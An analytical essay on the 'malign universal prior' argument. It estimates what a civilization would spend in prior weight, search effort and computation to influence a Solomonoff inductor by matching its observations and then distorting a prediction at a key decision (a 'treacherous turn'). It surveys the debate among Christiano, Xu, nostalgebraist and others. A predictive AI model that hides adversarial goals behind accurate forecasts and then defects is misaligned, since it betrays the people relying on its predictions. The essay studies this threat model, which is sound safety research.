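# What it would cost a civilization to manipulate the universal prior, and whether the gain would repay it

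## What a civilization would have to do to influence a Solomonoff inductor

Solomonoff induction is an idealized method of prediction based on Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It uses a probability distribution over strings of symbols, called the Solomonoff prior or universal prior, that favours strings printed by short computer programs. An inductor, meaning anyone who predicts this way, treats past observations as the start of a string and works out how the string probably continues. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that some of those short programs compute inhabited universes, and that the inhabitants might realize this and try to influence anyone who relies on the prior.

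Christiano calls such inhabitants consequentialists, by which he means agents with preferences. A civilization of them would have to find a decision that someone in another universe makes using the prior, work out what the decision-maker has observed, and place the same observations where a short program would read them. This would take resources that the civilization could use for other things. Whether the attempt is worth making depends on how many resources it takes and how much control the civilization gains.

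### How the prior predicts

Take a universal machine U, that is, a computer that can run any program. The prior gives a string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output on U begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The probability that the bit b comes next is then M(xb) / M(x). *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives both formulas in this form. One extra bit of program length halves a program's weight.

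The sum can also be read as a probability. If U's input is an endless series of fair coin flips, the input begins with a particular L-bit program with probability 2^(−L), so M(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x. Sterkenburg (2026) builds the definition this way in *Solomonoff Induction* and credits Levin with making it rigorous around 1970.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu 2020) uses the string 0101 to show how prediction works. Given 0101, an inductor compares the weights of 01010 and 01011 and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose, using invented lengths, that the only programs that fit are a 10-bit program that alternates forever and a 14-bit program that prints 0101 and then only ones. The first has 16 times the weight of the second, so the inductor assigns a probability of 16/17, about 94%, to the next bit being 0.

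Conditioning has removed every program that printed something other than 0101. The two that remain keep their original ratio of 16 to 1. A program that has matched the record so far therefore incurs no penalty for what it prints next, however odd.

The formula also contains no term for running time. A program that loops a googol times (10^100) can be shorter than one that loops some arbitrary forty-digit number of times, because a googol has a short description, while the arbitrary number takes about 133 bits to write down. So a short program can start a simple universe and run it long enough for life to appear and learn physics. Xu contrasts this with the speed prior, a variant that adds the logarithm of the running time to a program's length, which would add about 332 bits for a run of 10^100 steps.

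A program's length depends on the universal machine U that runs it. Many writers treat the choice of U as harmless because any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length. Sterkenburg points out that this guarantees little for a particular string, because if one may pick the two machines after seeing the string, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. A universe is therefore "simple" only relative to the machine that a given inductor uses. It is also impossible to compute the prior exactly, so a real inductor would have to approximate it or reason about it in the abstract, which critics of Christiano's argument have emphasized.

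### Two programs that print the same camera record

Christiano supposes that in 2020 somebody builds a camera for an AI, records the bits it produces, conditions the prior on that record, and uses the resulting predictions to make decisions with real economic stakes. The question is which programs print that record.

One of them is the intended model, which computes the universe that contains the camera and reads the camera's sensor. Its laws of physics may be brief, but its instructions for reading the sensor are not, because nothing in fundamental physics marks out a camera. The program has to single out one planet among many and one device on that planet, follow the device as it moves through space, and translate the state of its circuits into ones and zeros. Xu makes a similar point about predicting what a person will type. Computing the whole universe may well take a shorter program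 than computing the Earth alone, because the universe had simpler initial conditions, but the instruction to "pick out the typing" is still complicated.

The rival program computes some other universe. Xu's stock example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule that fits in a few bytes of code but can produce very rich patterns. Given enough room and time, the argument goes, such a universe produces life, which spreads until it controls much of what happens there. The program also needs an instruction to read bits from some feature of that universe, which serves as its output channel. If the inhabitants have arranged for that feature to spell out the camera's record, the program prints exactly what the intended model prints. Its code contains nothing about cameras or the Earth, because the inhabitants locate the camera within the computation, where their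 work adds nothing to the program's length.

Xu illustrates this kind of detour with an invented programming language in which the programmer must type every character ten times. The language also has one command that runs ordinary Python code, and the shortest program for almost any task uses that command. Similarly, the shortest program that outputs a camera's record might do so by simulating another civilization's universe.

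The rival only has to be short compared with other programs that fit the record equally well, and the intended model is already long. Xu adds that one simple universe with a civilization that cares about the decision is enough for the claim to hold, even if most civilizations are too complicated or have no interest.

### The argument since 2016

Vlad Mikulik restated the argument in a more general form in 2018. For some strings, specifying a program that contains a reasoner who decides to output the string may take fewer bits than specifying the process that would ordinarily generate it. Mikulik found this plausible but doubted that a civilization would have reason to put much effort into influencing the prior, since hardly anyone would use it in its true form.

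Xu's 2020 exposition collected and answered the objections then in circulation. The question of what a civilization would have to give up to manipulate the prior comes directly from one of them, called "computational burden". According to this objection, the prior ignores running time but the civilization can't, because any computation it uses to imitate other universes is unavailable for anything it values.

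About five years after the original post, Michael Cohen and Christiano debated this in detail. Cohen argued that inhabitants cannot see how a program reads its output from their universe, so they cannot deliberately control that output. Christiano replied with a long story about a civilization that works out the likely ways a program would read its output and writes for many of them at once. They did not reach agreement, but by the end they were comparing estimates, in bits, for the separate parts of the plan.

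In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist (2024) objected that a computable civilization cannot simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. It could simulate only users of some practical approximation, which would favour fast programs over slow ones that compute entire universes. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, held that the prior is not essential, because a predictor that thinks it may be inside one of many simulations that take little compute is open to the same manipulation. Matolcsi noted that in the Solomonoff version, a single simulation may be as effective as many if its location is simple to describe.

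Cole Wyeth once rejected Christiano's argument that the universal prior is malign, but now finds no obvious logical flaw in it (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, partly because manipulating it would demand so much of a civilization, including a large supply of computing power.

### Two currencies

A civilization that attempts this uses up part of the total matter, energy, computation and time it can ever reach. It also loses weight in the prior, which is best counted in bits. Anything that makes its programs longer, or less likely to print the right string, lowers their weight, and each bit lost halves it. This loss takes no resources from the civilization and matters only because it reduces the influence the attempt can have.

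A civilization can, to some extent, reduce the resources it expects to use by accepting a lower weight in the prior. In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano considers a civilization that makes the attempt with a probability of only 1%. Its expected use of resources and its weight both fall to a hundredth, and the loss of weight amounts to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The weight falls because, on the coin-flip reading of the prior, the civilization's random choice depends on further input bits, and only one run in a hundred contains the attempt.

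A civilization short of resources does much better to attempt manipulation rarely than to save on the accuracy of its predictions. A predictor that gave probability p to a bit that then occurred loses −log₂ p bits of weight, and the losses add up over the record (Sterkenburg calls this cumulative log loss). Suppose a civilization economizes on its simulations and gives 90% probability to each bit that the intended model predicts with certainty. It loses 0.15 bits per observation. After a thousand observations it has lost 152 bits, and its weight relative to the intended model has shrunk by a factor of more than 10^45.

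### The plan in order

A civilization has to learn the laws and initial conditions of its universe, which Christiano thinks human physics will probably do within the next billion years. It then has to write both down in the formal languages that inductors elsewhere might use, such as Turing machines or cellular automata, to find which ones give its universe a short description. A civilization would want to know the physics anyway, so the attempt mainly adds the survey of languages. Some civilizations in simple universes will never get this far or never care, so only part of the prior weight on those universes goes to civilizations that make the attempt. If one in a thousand does, the loss is about ten bits. Wyeth lists motive among the obstacles, and suspects that caring about influence over other universes rests on a philosophical mistake.

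In a passage that nostalgebraist quotes, Christiano describes the civilization searching the universes it cares about for places where someone uses the prior to make important decisions. It prefers inductors whose universal machine gives the civilization's own universe a short description, because its weight in the prior is greatest there. The search uses computation in the civilization's own universe, but it lets the civilization copy only the observations behind important decisions and so divide its weight among fewer strings. The literature calls this gain the anthropic update; "importance saving" is a plainer name.

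**Reproducing the observations.** Next the civilization must obtain the string that the target has seen, which in the camera example is the whole record. Christiano expected this to involve "running actual simulations". That takes computing power in the civilization's own universe, and it takes more if, as Xu warns, the use of the prior in other universes turns out to depend on precise historical detail. Errors reduce the civilization's weight at the steep rate just calculated.

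**Writing to an output channel.** The civilization has to make the string appear in a feature of its universe that a short program could read, such as one cell of a cellular automaton sampled at regular intervals. It has to build machinery to control that feature and give up whatever else it might have done with that part of its universe. The longer the instructions for reading the feature, the less weight the program has in the prior.

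**Predicting accurately until the decision.** No signal passes between the two universes, so the civilization never learns whether anyone has noticed. The inductor includes the civilization's programs in its sum, or reasons about what they would print. Everything on the channel before the decision must therefore match what the target observes. If a program prints one fixed string, a single wrong bit before that point removes it from the inductor's calculation. In its own universe, the civilization must control the channel for as long as the record lasts, and it gains nothing until the end.

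**Distorting the prediction.** At the decision, the civilization distorts its output in whatever way would move the target towards the choice the civilization prefers. Christiano calls this the treacherous turn. Xu argues that switching from accurate to distorted predictions doesn't make the program longer, because the inhabitants decide to switch and the program already computes the inhabitants. This holds as long as their choice of moment follows from their own physics and reasoning. If they pick at random among several moments, specifying the pick takes extra bits, as it would for any other random choice. The larger loss comes once the target observes something that contradicts the distorted prediction, which eliminates the programs that printed it and with them the civilization's weight with that inductor.

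### Costs paid once and costs paid for every target

A civilization can reuse the physics, the survey of languages and the basic machinery of a channel for any number of attempts. It must compute and transmit observations separately for each target, because each target has its own record. In searching for targets, it can reuse a general study of which civilizations come to use the prior, but it must examine each candidate separately.

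If a civilization needs F resources once and c more for each target, then influencing n targets takes F + nc, or F/n + c per target. Xu answers the computational burden objection by arguing that prediction is "a relatively fixed cost" and that there are many universes to influence. That argument addresses F/n but not c. Adding targets also reduces the weight each one receives, because the civilization must divide its programs among more strings, whether it draws a target at random or gives different channels to different targets. With equal shares, each target loses log₂ n bits. With a million targets, the fixed resources needed per target would fall to a millionth of F, but each target would lose about 20 bits of weight.

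## The cost of finding decisions worth influencing

A civilization that has worked out its own physics still knows nothing about anybody it might influence. It has to discover which civilizations in other universes rely on the Solomonoff prior, which version of the prior they use, which decisions they make with it, and which sensors supply their observations. It can't observe other universes, so it has to work all of this out through computation and reasoning.

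The version of the universal prior matters because a civilization's universe is simple only relative to some universal machines, and inductors who use other machines will give its programs almost no weight. In Christiano's story in the debate with Cohen, the inhabitants find that a Turing machine with 22 states describes their physics. They also learn that perhaps one civilization in a million defines its prior with something equivalent to Turing machines, which makes the rest poor targets.

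Sensors matter because the civilization has to match a string of bits, and two cameras pointed at the same scene produce different strings if they store pixels in different orders.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes how quickly these conditions reduce the number of candidates. Many universes have no observers, and some observers never invent the prior. Those who do will make few important decisions, use the prior for fewer still, and use the right version of it for even fewer. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that strongly favours a given civilization, and that about one decision in a thousand is important. A reviewer of the post asked for at least an attempt to estimate how many short programs contain would-be manipulators and how many contain users of the prior. The reviewer added that these might be the same programs, since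 both groups need universes that allow huge computations.

### Simulating universes or studying them

Christiano describes two ways to carry out the survey. In the more direct one, the civilization simulates universes it cares about and looks inside them for inductors. It weights each inductor by the prior probability that the inductor's machine gives to the civilization's universe, and by the value of changing the inductor's decision. It then uses rejection sampling to keep each inductor with probability proportional to its weight. This produces a list of targets and the data each one has fed into the prior.

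On Xu's guesses, the civilization would have to simulate between a million and a billion universes, on average, to find one that uses a suitable machine. It would then have to check about a thousand decisions in that universe to find an important one. It could save a lot of computation by abandoning lifeless universes early, but it could never simulate a universe as large as its own in full detail, because it has only part of its own universe to compute with. Christiano thinks direct sampling is probably intractable.

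The alternative is what Christiano calls an incredibly complex scientific project, lasting billions of years. The civilization would still run simulations, but would use them as samples to build a theory of how other civilizations develop. In the story, the inhabitants study which models of computation other societies invent, how those societies define the prior, and how they connect it to their sensors. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, calls this sort of theory "metacosmology". It covers the universes with simple laws that produce intelligent life, and the minds and civilizations that arise in them. Kosoy supposes that even a very capable reasoner could not predict any one universe in much detail but could estimate statistical properties of the whole collection.

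Such a theory might establish that inductors of a certain kind usually work with Turing machines and cameras, but the civilization would still have to compute what a particular camera recorded.

Christiano puts the effort of understanding how such an attempt might work at "a billion billion years" for a civilization much more sophisticated than ours, and calls this a tiny fraction of its energies. There is no calculation behind the figure, which comes from a story that Christiano says is not particularly realistic. Whether the fraction is tiny depends on what the civilization can reach. As an illustration, suppose that one settled star system supplies one year of this effort per year:

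| Settled systems, each lasting ten billion years | Total effort available, in years | Share taken by 10^18 years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 | 100 million times the total |
| 10^11 (roughly a large galaxy) | 10^21 | one thousandth |
| 10^20 | 10^30 | one trillionth |

A civilization with a single star system could never finish the search. The search would use a noticeable share of a galaxy's resources, but hardly any of the resources of a billion galaxies. The civilization also wouldn't have to commit all those resources at the start. Christiano points out that it would have plenty of time to simulate others and learn how much influence is available before trying to exert any, so it could begin with a small survey and stop if the results were poor.

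### The computational burden objection

A critic raised the computational burden objection with Christiano, arguing that a civilization might decide that manipulating the universal prior isn't worth the computation it takes. Besides continuing one string of bits, the critic said, the inhabitants have to work out which universes they care about and where in those universes anyone makes momentous decisions with the prior, and perhaps simulate their own universe to choose an output channel. In return they get a "pretty measly influence" over someone's beliefs. The critic thought they might well prefer to use the computation for something like simulating happy copies of themselves. Christiano replied that the inhabitants' job is easy enough, but agreed that the question is somewhat complicated and that the original post had not argued for this answer.

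Xu calls the size of the burden an empirical matter, and replies that a civilization can spread a roughly fixed amount of effort over many universes. This is correct for the survey's general findings, but how much it helps depends on the work that must be repeated for each target. The following illustrative figures take Christiano's 10^18 years of effort as the fixed part and assume that finding and checking each target takes another 10^10 years. The last column shows what each target loses when the civilization divides its weight equally.

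| Targets | Fixed effort per target | Total effort per target | Weight lost at each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^18 | 10^18 | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10 bits |
| 1 million | 10^12 | 1.01 × 10^12 | 20 bits |
| 1 billion | 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^10 | 30 bits |
| 1 trillion | 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^10 | 40 bits |

Going from a million targets to a billion cuts the cost per target by a factor of about 92. Going from a billion to a trillion cuts it by only about 9% and reduces the weight at each target by another ten bits. In this example, the fixed cost equals the total recurring cost at 10^8 targets. Beyond that point, most of the cost comes from individual searches, so spreading the fixed cost over more targets saves little.

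A civilization that finds targets by simulating universes at random will probably need a lot of computation per target, because it must also simulate all the universes it discards. A good theory of where to look would reduce that computation, but developing the theory would take more work at the start.

Xu adds that some universes will have far more computing power than others, and that their inhabitants might find it relatively easy to predict how simpler universes use the prior. Christiano similarly tells the critic that small universes don't need to be able to do the work, as long as some inhabitants of very big universes can do it and also care about small ones. Whether a computation counts as large then depends on how it compares with the resources of something like the largest 1% of universes in the prior.

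This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the resources of a typical civilization, but it relies more heavily on the assumption that the richest universes contain people with the right interests. Wyeth adds that the target's universe should preferably be simple, because otherwise the manipulators have to run far more simulations before one happens to include the target.

### Decisions that depend on exact history

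A general theory of civilizations works best when the details of history don't matter much. If nearly every society with cameras and computers ended up using the prior in the same way, a rough simulation would be enough to find out how. If the details matter, as Xu warns they may, the manipulating civilization would need very precise simulations.

Christiano considers finding decisions worth influencing the hardest part of the calculation, harder than the search over possible universes. In some cases an exact simulation of history would predict the target's data much better than an approximate one, but would take a great deal of computation. Christiano therefore concludes that the true prior, conditioned on real data, might be benign because nobody has the resources to match the data exactly. Someone who merely reasons about the prior would not be protected in this way, because that person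 can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can.

Xu considers turning this sensitivity into a defence. The inductor could choose its universal machine based on very precise historical data. A civilization would then have to simulate that history to learn which version of the prior the inductor was using. If it couldn't, it wouldn't know whether the inductor's machine favoured its own universe, so it would lose the advantage of concentrating on inductors whose machines do. This is meant to make every civilization lose interest in the decision.

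Suppose that 30 bits taken from old weather records select one of about a billion machines, and that only one of those machines gives a particular civilization's universe a short description. A civilization that knows the climate but not the exact weather records has about one chance in a billion of being favoured, and it can't tell this inductor from a billion others that are almost all useless to it. Recording 30 bits takes the inductor almost no effort, while the civilization may have to reproduce centuries of weather to recover them.

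Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the priors given by different universal machines converge as data accumulates. That suggests an inductor with plenty of data would lose little accuracy by leaving the choice of machine to history. The choice could still do harm in a single important decision, because long-run convergence doesn't guarantee that the predictions will agree by any particular time.

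Xu names two assumptions behind the defence. The first is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true for every universe. A civilization with enough computing power could reproduce the weather along with everything else. The second is that the civilization would not reproduce the historical data anyway. If the camera's own record contains the data, a civilization that can match the record can work out the choice of machine without extra work.

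The other assumption is that the universes among which influence is spread can't coordinate. Whichever machine the weather selects will give some universes short descriptions. If the inhabitants of all these universes could agree without communicating, each could try to influence the target on behalf of the group, and whichever of them the machine favoured would have the influence. Philosophers call this acausal cooperation, in which each party does its part because it can work out that the others, reasoning the same way, will do theirs. So the defence makes manipulation harder for a civilization acting alone but may do little against a coalition that divides the work.

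### Can a civilization study users of a prior that nobody can compute?

So far the survey has looked expensive but possible. If nostalgebraist's objection is right, there may be no coherent way to carry it out.

The prior is uncomputable, so the civilization can simulate only people who use some computable substitute for it. But the argument is supposed to be about the true prior, and nobody had shown that studying users of the substitute would let a civilization influence them through the true prior.

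Suppose, then, that the substitute resembles the prior closely enough to run many programs, including the one that computes the civilization's own universe. When the civilization simulates a user of the substitute, the simulation contains a copy of the civilization, which is simulating the same user, and so on. Each level also has to compute irrelevant things, such as distant galaxies and other people's programs, so each copy runs more slowly than the one that contains it.

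Suppose a thousandth of the computing steps in the civilization's universe go to the simulated universe, a thousandth of those go to the user's procedure, and a thousandth of those go to the civilization's program. The copy of the civilization then advances one step for every billion steps outside. When the copy reaches the century in which the civilization writes to its output channel, the real civilization is a billion times older. The civilization therefore learns how the user reads the channel only long after it has written to it.

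nostalgebraist allows that the inhabitants might skip ahead by inference. They could guess that a channel someone has used once will be used again. Deciding what to write on it is harder, because they would have to forecast events in the user's world over an extremely long period that their simulation had not yet reached.

Finally, nostalgebraist objects that practical substitutes for the universal prior favour fast programs, so they would give little weight to the civilization's slow one. nostalgebraist concludes that civilizations can't reason about the universal prior itself well enough to use their influence over it, and can't influence the substitutes they can reason about.

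One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests such a substitute, which gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that finish within a time limit. It is computable and keeps an analogue of Solomonoff induction's guarantee on total prediction error, measured against programs that meet the same limits. Another commenter points out that a time limit will usually exclude our own universe as a hypothesis, because computing it step by step is so inefficient. The first commenter accepts this, since most science outside particle physics consists of finding approximations that take less computation.

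### Reasoning in place of simulation

The people who replied to nostalgebraist mostly denied that the civilization has to simulate its target in full. One respondent compared the civilization to one of ten experts recruited to advise a government on a decision. The expert can guess what makes the government trust an adviser, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government and all ten experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so the expert has to reason about their reasoning too. The respondent agreed and said this makes the situation an ordinary game, which the best player will usually win.

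Another participant proposed a geometry puzzle in which several people receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. A skilled player can work out from each person's facts who can solve it and how closely the others can bound the answer. If everyone is good at geometry, the player doesn't need to model anyone's thoughts. The participant speculated that the same might be true of civilizations and the prior.

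A short comment gave the most direct answer to the objection about nested simulations. A user of the prior only has to do some reasoning about it, and the civilization can simulate that reasoning quickly without simulating everything the reasoning is about. This fits Christiano's account, in which nobody runs all the relevant programs and the target is a system that reasons abstractly about the prior.

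Some answer of this kind seems necessary, because a civilization and its target can't fully simulate each other. A civilization with enough computing power to simulate its target in full will usually have a program too slow for the target to run. One commenter pointed out that if the computer running an approximation of the prior is too weak to finish such programs, they contribute nothing. A target that could finish them would need far more computing power than the civilization, which then couldn't simulate the target. Xu's remark that computationally rich universes can easily predict poor ones therefore helps only if the poor ones can reach correct conclusions about the rich ones by reasoning.

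nostalgebraist observed that a target who reasons only abstractly, about what civilizations do in general, will never notice what one particular civilization does, so that civilization gains nothing by acting. Christiano had earlier described a middle course, in which the target simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to influencing the prior. This would give a civilization an ordinary reason to commit. It would take much less computing than simulating civilizations to the end, though still far more than abstract reasoning.

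### Do small errors stay small?

Another reply is to defend the idealization itself, since theorists often work out the perfect case first and adjust for differences later. On this view, one can assume that the inhabitants approximate the prior well, because competent agents would, and revise the conclusion if real methods turn out to have a systematic bias. The respondent also denied that prediction methods always favour fast computation, citing theories in physics as a counterexample.

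nostalgebraist answered with an idea from applied mathematics. In many problems, adding a very small complication changes the solution by a very small amount. In others, known as singular perturbation problems, any complication at all changes the solution's character, however small it is. Air flowing past a wing is a standard example. The viscosity of air is tiny, but it creates a thin boundary layer along the wing's surface, and a calculation that ignores it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

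nostalgebraist suspects that approximating the prior is a problem of this second type. With exact access to the prior there is only one prior to consider, and it contains programs that consult that very same prior. With approximations, the outer version contains programs that use a rougher version, whose programs use a rougher one again. To know what happens at the top, one has to know what the whole series does. nostalgebraist did not claim to know whether it settles down. There is also no reason to suppose that the initial error can be made as small as one likes, because a computable procedure is standing in for an uncomputable one.

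For example, if the top level has an error of 1% and each deeper level adds half as much error as the one above, the total never exceeds 2%. If each level instead adds twice as much as the one above, the total passes 100% after seven levels and the prediction is worthless.

The respondent agreed that this was the crux, and that the argument for manipulation would fail if the problem were singular, but thought it probably wasn't. The main evidence was chess programs. To choose a move, a program has to consider an opponent who is considering the program's replies, and so on. It can't continue this indefinitely, so some programs are written to assume that both sides play at random beyond a certain depth, and this works quite well. This is an example of errors mattering less at deeper levels. But programmers could test the method by playing games and counting wins. A civilization trying to influence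 the prior never learns whether its attempts worked, so it would have to establish by theory alone that its errors shrink.

The respondent also mentioned reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random where any definite answer would prove false. A critic feared that this would destroy the civilization's message. If the civilization looks up the oracle's prediction of what it will write and then does the opposite, the only consistent prediction is an even mixture, which is noise. If it always does what the oracle predicts, many predictions are consistent, and the setup doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

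The respondent replied that a message can still carry information despite this. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. The critic answered that a prediction can be informative only to the extent that it doesn't depend on the oracle's output. The respondent pointed to ordinary games, where each player's choice depends on the other's and theory still narrows down what they will do. The critic conceded this and asked for a proper mathematical model, which nobody in the discussion supplied.

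In a separate exchange, a commenter questioned whether the uncomputability is so severe, since a single program can approach the prior from below by running more and more programs for longer. nostalgebraist replied that nobody can compute how far the approximation is from the prior, so its output at any given time could be arbitrarily bad. The commenter mostly agreed, and added that a randomized machine can draw samples from the prior, but that these can't be used to estimate the conditional probabilities that prediction requires. The commenter still thought such approximations might be good enough in practice.

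### What each side needs to be true

Christiano's position holds only if some targets reason about the prior in a way that is simple enough for a civilization to predict and still good enough to give slow programs roughly the weight they have in the true prior. The errors must also shrink from level to level, or the reasoning must bypass the levels altogether. Because a civilization can choose its targets, this doesn't have to be true of most inductors.

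Nostalgebraist's objection succeeds only if no such targets are worth influencing. This would be true if every method people adopt ignores slow programs, or if any method good enough to account for them is too complicated for those programs' inhabitants to predict. Wyeth sees a related obstacle to cooperation between manipulators. They live in computable universes and have no access to the prior, so they may also find it difficult to reason about one another.

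Neither side has a formal model, and the examples from chess and geometry show only that reasoning about other reasoners often works in easier settings. A civilization with a billion galaxies would barely notice if the survey took ten times as long as Christiano imagined, but if nostalgebraist is right, no amount of resources would produce a usable list of targets. An estimate therefore has to include some probability that the survey fails completely, which lowers the expected gain from all the resources the civilization later puts into data and output channels.

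## The computing cost of reproducing the inductor's observations

Once a civilization has chosen a target, it has to compute what the target's sensor recorded. The share of its resources this takes depends on how much computing it can ever do and how closely its record has to match the real one.

### How much computing a civilization can do

In our universe, energy limits the speed of a computer. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies the theorem to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass-energy to compute. Such a computer could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second on roughly 10^31 bits, at a temperature of about a billion degrees.

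Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, estimated how much computing all the matter within the cosmic horizon could have done. Multiplying the energy of that matter by the age of the universe and dividing by ħ gives a limit of about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. The matter can store about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too. Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations.

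The heat released by erasing bits also limits computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, can in principle avoid most erasures, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. A civilization with a fixed store of energy can therefore perform only a limited number of erasures, though it can perform more at lower temperatures.

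Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimated how many bits a civilization could erase using the ordinary matter of one supercluster of galaxies. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin and will cool to about 10^-30 kelvin over the next 1.4 trillion years. A joule used then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used today. If the civilization uses up its matter before protons decay, in about 10^33 years, they give a total of 10^80 erasures. That figure looks like a mistake, because the power, duration and temperature they give for that case imply about 2.5 × 10^90. If the civilization runs at 10^-8 kelvin, drawing about as much power as a large power plant for 5.7 × 10^44 years, it reaches 10^93. At the lowest possible temperature it could reach 10^115, but with a pause of 10^17 years for each erasure.

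Expansion adds less than cooling does. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization whose probes travel at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 70,000 times the mass of one supercluster. Most of that mass is dark matter, which may be hard to use.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the reason for waiting. They argue that the basic resource is negentropy, the amount by which matter falls short of maximum disorder, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. A civilization could let heat flow from hot matter to cold matter, use the flow to erase errors, and put the resulting disorder into matter it controls, without sacrificing anything later. Waiting would help only after the civilization had taken over all the matter it could reach and brought it to one temperature.

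If Bennett and colleagues are right, a civilization can start simulating other universes early without wasting its resources. They also leave open whether a colder background would still provide any gain in a more realistic model of cosmology, so 10^93 may be too high.

For comparison, a civilization with far fewer resources might have a single computer with the mass of a large planet. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) cites a rough estimate of 10^42 operations per second for such a computer, using only mechanisms that people already understand. Over ten billion years it would perform about 3 × 10^59 operations. The comparisons below use this figure and 10^93 as the two budgets, and count every operation as one erasure, which overstates the number of erasures that a civilization with good reversible computers would need.

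Other universes may have different limits. Conway's Game of Life has no energy to run out of and no heat to remove, since every cell updates at every step whatever it contains. The scarce resources are space and time. If a civilization spreads outwards at a steady speed, the area it controls grows with the square of the time, so the total number of cell updates it has controlled grows with the cube. Waiting ten times as long gives it a thousand times the computing. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) notes that people inside a simulation can't tell whether an amount of computing that looks enormous to them is trivial to whoever runs it. The same applies here, because a universe with a short program need not have our thermodynamics.

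### Simulating a whole universe

Lloyd's 10^120 operations are also the minimum a quantum computer would need to simulate our universe exactly up to the present. All the matter within the horizon, computing since the Big Bang, could therefore simulate its own history at most once. The supercluster civilization would need 10^27 times as many operations as it has available.

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Vazza (2025) reached a similar conclusion by estimating the energy required. Vazza used the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information inside a sphere of radius R containing energy E to 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For the observable universe, this gives 3.5 × 10^124 bits. Vazza then multiplied this number by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at today's background temperature. By this estimate, encoding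 just the starting state would take about 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the observable universe.

Both calculations include detail far below the size of an atom. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* suggests that following every atom in the observable universe at normal speed might take more than 10^80 operations per second. Over 14 billion years that would be about 4 × 10^97 operations, still some 40,000 times the supercluster budget. Broad statistics require much less. In earlier work, Vazza found that roughly 10^17 bits can describe how the large-scale web of galaxies evolves, but such a description wouldn't include what one camera on one planet recorded.

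So a civilization with physics like ours needs a smaller target, or it has to leave things out.

### Simulating one planet

The obvious way to reduce the computation is to simulate only the Earth. Vazza calculates that a complete description of the Earth takes up to 9.8 × 10^74 bits. Encoding them at the background temperature would take about as much energy as converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy would release, and every time step would take about that much again. After a million steps, the total would match the rest energy of the Milky Way.

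No instrument on Earth can detect such fine detail, so Vazza also considers a coarser simulation that still agrees with what people have measured throughout the planet. The strictest limit comes from neutrinos, which pass through the Earth and have reached energies of about 10^17 electronvolts. Their wavelength at that energy is about 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres, which Vazza takes as the coarsest resolution that agrees with the data. At this resolution the description shrinks to 1.65 × 10^51 bits, which the civilization could encode with the energy the Sun radiates in two minutes.

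Running this simulation is harder than starting it. To model those neutrinos correctly, it must advance in steps of about 4 × 10^-32 seconds. Vazza assumes the computer is a microscopic black hole, the fastest that known physics allows, but one simulated second still takes between 4 × 10^13 and 3 × 10^15 seconds, or roughly 1.3 million to 100 million years. (Vazza converts the lower figure to 14 million years, apparently by mistake.) Running the simulation in real time would take more power than all the stars in the visible universe could supply.

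Vazza concludes that a simulation this slow is implausible for any purpose. Influencing the Solomonoff prior may be an exception, because the prior doesn't penalize running time. Simulating a century at these speeds would take between 4 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^17 years. Stars will have stopped shining long before then, but the supercluster civilization's energy would last more than 10^44 years.

The number of operations matters more than the delay. If each step takes one operation per bit, a simulated second takes 4 × 10^82 operations and a century about 1.3 × 10^92, or 13% of the supercluster budget. The Earth's whole history of 4.5 billion years would take nearly six million times the budget. Vazza also tries a longer step of 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. With that step, a century takes about 5 × 10^80 operations, which is less than a trillionth of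 the budget and lower than the first estimate by a factor of more than 10^11.

These estimates leave out the computation needed to find the starting state. A civilization can't begin its simulation in 1920 unless it knows the condition of the Earth in that year, which it has no way to observe. It could compute that condition from the universe's simple beginning, but that would require simulating the whole universe. Or it could make up a typical planet, but that planet would have its own history and different cameras, so the simulation wouldn't reproduce the inductor's observations.

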